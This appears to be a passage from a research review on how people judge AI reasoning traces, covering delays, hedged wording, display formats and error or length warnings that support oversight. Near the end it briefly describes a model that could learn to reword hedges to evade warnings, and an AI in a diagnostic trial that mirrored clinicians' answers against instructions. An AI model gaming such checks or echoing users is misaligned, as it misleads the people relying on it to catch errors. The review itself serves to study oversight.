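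In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) found similar reactions to a visible "thinking" display. In their experiment, 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Two groups saw a panel of text for five seconds before the advice appeared, and a third saw no panel. The text was a brief statement of the chatbot's aims, not a reasoning trace. One group read a promise of empathy, and the other read a promise of expert guidance based on reliable knowledge.

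The same prompt produced the advice for all three groups, but people who saw a panel promising expertise gave the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 from those who saw no panel. One participant said the panel confirmed that the chatbot used reliable sources, although the panel did not affect how the model produced the advice. Several others took the pause as a sign of care, while one found it irritating. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly. The panel added both text and a wait, so we can't tell which mattered more.

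Efendić and colleagues found almost the opposite for predictions by algorithms. Across seven studies with 1,928 participants, people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate than fast ones, and slow predictions from humans to be more accurate. In one study, participants imagined forecasting a company's sales with help from either a colleague or an algorithm, whose predictions arrived either "immediately" or "after a long pause". The effects in the first two studies were small, at 0.11 to 0.25 standard deviations.

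Participants took slowness as a sign of effort whether a person or an algorithm made the prediction. But they thought prediction was hard for people and easy for an algorithm, so they saw no reason why more effort should improve the algorithm's prediction. If users think about reasoning models in the same way, a long wait will worry them when a question seems easy and reassure them when it seems hard. The reassurance would often be misplaced, because wrong attempts tend to have longer traces than correct ones on hard mathematics problems too.

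The experiments' designs may also explain some of the difference. Participants in the first two studies by Efendić and colleagues saw both fast and slow predictions from the same source, whereas each of Tan and colleagues' participants experienced only one delay. Efendić and colleagues also found that people judged slow algorithmic predictions more harshly as they gained experience with the algorithm. A regular user who notices an unusually slow answer may therefore be more suspicious than a participant who waits 20 seconds every time.

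### Waiting in everyday use

In ordinary use, a longer wait does not seem to make an answer more convincing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, where some answers arrived late because the model's provider was busy. These delays had little to do with the question, so they come close to a natural experiment on waiting time. When an answer took twice as long as usual, its chance of winning a vote changed by an estimated −5.4 to +1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

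Waiting did affect whether people continued the conversation. When the first answers took twice as long, visitors were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask another question. Most of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations.

How the text appeared had a much larger effect on votes. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer, which appeared almost at once instead of gradually. The researchers found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also about seven percentage points more likely to call them incorrect when they appeared at once.

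This may be because an instant answer suggests that little work went into it, or because text that appears gradually is easier to follow. The data can't separate these explanations. Voters gave "incorrect" as their reason, even though their judgement depended partly on how the answer was delivered. A trace or summary that appears gradually before an answer could also make the answer more convincing, whether it is right or wrong.

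Designers can also deliberately create an impression of effort. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes an experiment in which users with low trust in an AI see the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before its prediction, although the AI does no extra reasoning. The researchers hypothesized that the message would make these users less likely to reject good advice. Any increase in trust would apply to wrong answers too.

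### Confident and hesitant wording

Listeners take pauses and fillers such as "um" as signs of how much a speaker knows. *Studying Alignment in a Collaborative Learning Activity via Automatic Methods* (Norman, Dinkar and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Smith and Clark and by Brennan and Williams that links such fillers to hesitation and uncertainty.

Small interjections do not always signal doubt. Norman and colleagues studied teams of children solving a problem together and found that the successful teams said "oh" more often when one child was following another's instructions than at other times. The word "wait" is similarly ambiguous in a reasoning trace.

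A slow reply from a person is also ambiguous. Efendić and colleagues describe a study in which people judged someone who kept a lost wallet as less dishonest if they had decided slowly, because the delay suggested inner conflict. On a difficult task, people take slowness as a sign of effort. They could interpret a long, hesitant trace as a sign of either conflict or effort.

Readers respond to doubt in an AI's explanations. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". This pattern held for all three models.

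The researchers then simulated a model that expresses doubt accurately by keeping only the judgements for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these judgements, participants' confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. This suggests that people can use hedging without special instructions, as long as the hedging is accurate. Participants' own answers did not improve, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

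*Critical or Compliant?* varied both the wording and the correctness of an AI's reasoning. Each of its 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, along with the AI's reasoning and its judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some left out a necessary step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. The wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the judgement, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

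| Wording | Said there was an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but barely affected their agreement or trust. The difference between hedged and neutral wording was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that confident wording reduces error reporting more than hedging increases it.

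The first column seems to include the sound reasoning as well as the flawed. People reported errors in 15.5% of the sound examples, 39.4% of those with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. The average of all four is about 48%, which is closer to the figures in the table than the 58% average for the three flawed kinds. Confident wording may therefore have made people worse at finding errors, or less willing to report an error whether or not there was one. The study does report that the effect was strongest for missing steps, which are also the hardest errors to notice (a d' of 0.75, compared with about 1.5 for the other two).

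People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who found one trusted it much less (1.99). Participants had to say whether there was an error, so they probably read more critically than ordinary users do. Moral judgements also have no agreed answer for readers to check against.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 participants six answers each to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answers came with step-by-step reasoning, some of which ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt.

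| Last sentence | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| None | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Uncertain | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning, so a single sentence changed their decisions about as much as a flaw in the reasoning did. It made no clear difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when the participant pressed a button, although each group had only 22 or 23 people.

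Participants also said they liked to see the AI correct itself. The preference is reasonable, because Qwen3-4B's attempts at mathematics problems were more often right when it revised an earlier step. The preference also suggests that readers may distinguish between a model that says it is unsure and one that finds and fixes a mistake.

### Hedged answers that are right

Hedging helps people catch errors only if it leads them to reject a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. People might look more closely at a hedged answer and find the mistake. They might also reject some hedged answers without checking them, in which case hedging helps only to the extent that it is more common in wrong answers.

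None of these experiments directly compares how people treat hedged right answers and hedged wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that people discount both by a similar amount, because participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, however long the explanation was. In the example that Sun and colleagues give, the answer about Miami is right even when the reasoning is flawed. If the same was true of their other questions, every answer that people rejected because of expressed doubt was right.

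A rough calculation shows that trusting hedged answers slightly less would achieve little. Suppose people accept 91% of unhedged answers and 84% of hedged ones, as in the study by Sun and colleagues, and don't check any of them. The result then depends on how often hedging appears in right and wrong answers.

| Hedging appears in | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
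| Half of right and half of wrong answers | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| 70% of right and 95% of wrong answers, as in the SELFDOUBT study | 86% | 84% | 0.08 |
| Only wrong answers | 91% | 84% | 0.35 |

Even if every wrong answer came with hedging and no right answer did, these people would accept 84% of the wrong ones. If they reacted more strongly to hedging, they would catch more errors, but with realistic hedging they would also reject many more right answers. The acceptance rates come from fairly easy questions, and the calculation covers only the effect of hedging on people who cannot check the answer. People who knew an answer was wrong would reject it more often.

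### Whether users notice the pattern

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who read raw traces treat long or hesitant ones as a warning, either unprompted or after being told about the pattern. The closest evidence is from the small preliminary study in *When the Chain Breaks*, where one participant looked for errors in "the repetitive thinking process". Others examined the model's initial plan or its main assumptions, searched the web, or compared the trace with what they already knew.

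Users would have difficulty learning from experience that long traces are a warning sign. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its long traces are as informative as in the earlier calculation for a typical AUROC. Someone who checks 50 answers would find about nine right answers with long traces and only two or three wrong ones. To notice the warning sign, they would have to compare the error rate for long traces with the rate for the others. Most users check far fewer than 50 answers and may never discover some of the errors.

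Telling people about the pattern would avoid this problem, but they might then reject more answers, both right and wrong. An experiment could give two groups the same right and wrong answers with their original traces, and tell only one group that this model's wrong answers tend to have longer traces. If the explanation helps, that group should accept fewer wrong answers, with a much smaller drop in the number of right answers it accepts. Researchers could also lengthen or shorten the traces without changing the answers, to see whether people respond to length itself or to something else in the text.

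## Displays that make checking easier

A trace of several thousand tokens is hard to check line by line. A designer can lay out the reasoning so that mistakes are easier to find, have software warn users about suspicious traces, or ask users for their own answer before they see the model's.

### Plain steps and structured formats

Lim and colleagues used six formats to show 50 students GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Some solutions contained one planted error, either a miscalculation or a false premise. Students marked the step they thought was wrong, said there was no error, or said they could not tell.

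| Format | Flawed solutions doubted | Correct step found | Sound solutions doubted | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Majority vote of five attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 13 |
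| Series of subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 11 |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 7 |

Students doubted at least 92% of the flawed solutions in every format, so the format hardly affected whether they noticed an error, but it did affect whether they could find it. The gap in finding errors between plain steps and the plan format, which got the most votes, is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason for the gap is that a mistake in a plan reappears when the model carries the plan out, so readers could plausibly locate the error in either place. The difference in false alarms, two against five, could easily be due to chance.

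Catching errors was probably easier here than in real use. Each student saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so a flawed version could stand out by comparison. The solutions were also short, averaging about four steps. Much of the work of checking a trace of thousands of tokens is finding the few sentences that matter, and plain text may be a poor format for that.

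### Interactive displays and highlighting

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary text with three interactive displays. All three put the problem and a summary of its key numbers next to the solution, gave each variable its own colour and let readers move through the steps with buttons. One showed the reasoning as text, one as simple code and one as a graph.

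The researchers randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to one display each. Every student judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained a planted error.

| Display | Judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
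| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The first column is weak evidence, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group did. With only one correct solution per student, the study can barely measure false alarms. The second column is more convincing, since a student who guessed would rarely pick the step with the error out of four to seven. All three interactive displays beat ordinary text on this measure. They did not differ significantly from one another in overall accuracy, so the layout they share may matter more than the graph. The time differences were not significant either.

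Coloured highlights do not always help. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each judged ten AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half the answers in the pool were wrong, and the models had made the errors themselves. One group saw the reasoning with key facts highlighted, and the other saw it without highlights.

| Display | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | d' | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
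| No highlights | 78.8% | 27.8% | 1.39 | 62 s |
| Highlights | 84.5% | 45.2% | 1.14 | 47 s |

Students worked a quarter faster with highlights but missed far more errors. *HoT* argues that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. At these rates, this is true when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But the gain comes from accepting more answers, both right and wrong, as with the persuasive trace in the invented example at the start of this report.

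Several differences could explain why colour accompanied better checking in one study and worse in the other. Zhou and colleagues' displays took readers through the solution and kept the problem's numbers in view, while highlights may have encouraged students to skim. Students who see mostly flawed solutions may also become more suspicious than students who see an even mix of flawed and correct ones.

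### Graphs for verbal and visual problems

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested graphs on harder material with 204 people in the United States. The graphs showed which statements supported or contradicted a conclusion, and readers could expand the details. Other participants read the same content as organised text. About half solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, and the rest solved visual puzzles about patterns in grids of shapes.

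Each person answered 15 questions. After each one, they saw the AI's reasoning and could change their answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of the questions.

On hard verbal questions, people shown graphs followed the wrong reasoning 20 percentage points less often than people shown text, and gave the right answer instead 18 points more often. Graphs had no such benefit on easy verbal questions, but only one of those questions came with wrong reasoning, so that comparison is weak.

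On visual puzzles, people with graphs rejected right reasoning 19 points more often and corrected wrong reasoning 23 points less often. They also spent less time on each question (28 seconds versus 37). A graph of statements may suit a logical argument, but readers have to go back to the picture to check a claim about shapes. Participants asked for highlights on the picture itself.

People shown graphs gave lower satisfaction ratings than people shown text on verbal puzzles, where graphs helped, and higher ratings on visual puzzles, where graphs did harm. These ratings and the votes in the study by Lim and colleagues are a good reason not to choose a display by asking users which they like.

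The verbal result is among the better evidence that a display can help people resist wrong reasoning. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the graphs and matching texts as tidy arguments for a given answer, so the experiment could not test whether a graph of a raw trace would preserve the length or hesitation that might warn a reader. The two-sided explanations in the exam experiment, which also reduced false acceptance, have the same limitation.

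### Automatic flags on individual steps

Software can also look for mistakes before the user starts reading. *When the Chain Breaks* describes ReasonDiag, a tool that splits long traces into sentences, works out how they depend on each other, checks factual claims by web search and tests logical steps with a solver. It then marks suspected errors in red and the model's expressions of uncertainty in grey, with lines to the steps they refer to.

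In a test on 13 traces, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the errors that human annotators had found, but only 31% of its flags were correct. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong caught 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. ReasonDiag's designers deliberately accepted more false alarms because they thought users could dismiss a bad flag more easily than they could find an unflagged error.

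Even a correctly flagged error often doesn't affect the answer. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), 79.6% of the errors in reasoning traces had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still right, leaving about 14% that led to a wrong one. If that share applied to ReasonDiag's correct flags, only four or five of every 100 flags overall would mark an error that led to a wrong answer. The two studies used different traces, so this estimate is rough, but a display that counts flags would still alarm people too often.

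ReasonDiag partly addresses this by drawing the path from an error to the answer. One participant used it on DeepSeek-R1's answer to a question about a baseball player's 1977 season. The model first gave a statistic with "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established in later steps without checking it. The participant followed the lines back to the original doubt.

Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Nobody used an ordinary trace for comparison, so the ratings do not show that people caught more errors with the tool.

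### Warnings based on length or hedging

A simpler tool would warn the user when a trace is unusually long or hesitant, without assessing its argument. Nobody seems to have tested such a warning with people. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) is the closest study. It simulated sending the questions with the longest outputs to a human expert, using 500 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

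Sending an expert the 7.5% of questions on which Qwen3-235B reasoned longest reduced the error rate on the remaining questions from about 3% to 1%. For DeepSeek-R1, sending 20% reduced it from about 6% to 3%. The method brought no improvement for OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's methods for optimising the reasoning made its length less informative. Reasoning length may therefore be a useful warning for open models but useless for a commercial one.

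The Qwen3 result implies that the model got about nine of the 38 questions sent to the expert wrong, or roughly one in four. That rate is useful for deciding what to check. But the simulation assumes that the expert is always right, and these are likely to be the hardest questions. An expert who also got a quarter of them wrong would make as many errors on them as the model.

False alarms are a danger with real users. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the earlier calculation gave nearly four false alarms for every correct warning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews research on automation, notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. It also describes the opposite problem, in which people miss errors the aid did not flag.

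That second problem could cancel out the benefit. Suppose a user reads 100 wrong answers and catches 40 without any warnings. With warnings on 51 of them, as in the earlier calculation, the user catches 60% of those, or about 31. If the user becomes less careful with the other 49 and catches only 20%, that adds about ten, for a total of about 41, almost the same as without warnings.

The cut-off is another weak point. Zellinger and Thomson set theirs from the model's own outputs on the same set of problems, so they did not test it on new tasks. Normal trace length varies so much between tasks that a cut-off chosen on general academic questions could flag most competition problems. Flagging a fixed share of traces, such as the longest tenth, keeps the number of warnings steady even when the model improves, so a larger share of them are then false. A provider could set separate cut-offs for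 different kinds of question, since it has the full traces and far more data than any user, but it also has a commercial reason to show few warnings.

Warnings based on wording are easier to defeat. If a company trained a model to avoid warnings based on SELFDOUBT's ratio, the model could learn to write "let me check" more often and "maybe" less often while making just as many mistakes. Training on user satisfaction could have the same effect unintentionally if users dislike answers with warnings. Length is harder to disguise by changing the wording, but a company can train a model to write shorter traces or cap their length.

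Labeling answers as safe avoids some false alarms. SELFDOUBT accepted answers with no hedging, and 96% of them were correct. However, only a quarter of answers met this rule, and it depends on the model's wording as much as a warning label does.

Asking the model to rate its own progress does not solve the problem. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that the confidence ratings models write during a trace rarely reflect the models' errors.

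The evidence on other uncertainty displays is mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites lab studies in which uncertainty cues reduced overreliance and highlighting based on confidence helped people catch errors. It also cites a study in which marking uncertain words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them decide when to rely on the AI. Palod and colleagues mention earlier work in which confidence scores brought trust closer to the system's accuracy without improving decisions, because users could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. A length warning would have the same limit, because users would still need a way to check the answers it flags.

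Users might also respond to warnings by choosing a lower effort setting. Long traces accompany errors, but Zellinger and Thomson point out that making a model reason for longer can improve its accuracy. They compare this to hospitals, where the sickest patients get the strongest medicine. Lowering the effort setting might therefore lead to fewer warnings but more wrong answers.

### Asking for the user's answer first

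A display can also hide the AI's answer until users have given their own. This is a cognitive forcing function, which *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes as an intervention that interrupts quick judgements at the time of a decision and prompts analytical thinking. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance.

An independent answer gives the user a warning sign that does not depend on the trace, but how good the sign is depends on the user. Suppose an AI gets 90% of four-option questions right, the user's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

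| User's accuracy alone | AI wrong when they agree | AI wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 5% | 13% |
| 60% | 2% | 19% |
| 80% | 1% | 34% |

In the earlier calculation, a long trace meant a 22% chance of error for a model of the same accuracy. Disagreement between the user and the AI is a better reason to check than a long trace if the user is right 80% of the time, but a worse one if the user is right 40% of the time. The method therefore does little for people who cannot solve the problem themselves, who most need help. The benefit is smaller for everyone if users and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

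Some experiments support the method in particular conditions. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) combined an initial decision with a display of the AI's intermediate steps and answers. This could help on difficult tasks where the AI's advice was misleading, and participants became less confident after checking it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several ways of making people think about AI-written plans and drafts, and found few significant differences in how well participants spotted errors or avoided overreliance.

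Answering first is evidently not enough by itself. People also answered first in the hiring experiment and in the visual-puzzle experiment with 27 students, and the AI's reasoning still swayed them without clear benefit. Neither experiment had a group that did not answer first, so answering first may have helped somewhat.

The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial that compared clinicians giving their diagnosis before or after the AI, although the AI showed diagnostic suggestions instead of reasoning traces. Clinicians were right 82% of the time when they went first and 85% when the AI did, which is not a clear difference. They took slightly longer when they went first, at 688 seconds per case against 631, but that could also be chance.

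In the same trial, when the AI responded after the clinician, it often mirrored the clinician's diagnosis despite instructions to reason independently. Such agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement in the table. To get an independent check, a user can write down their own answer before asking and keep it out of the chat until the model has answered.
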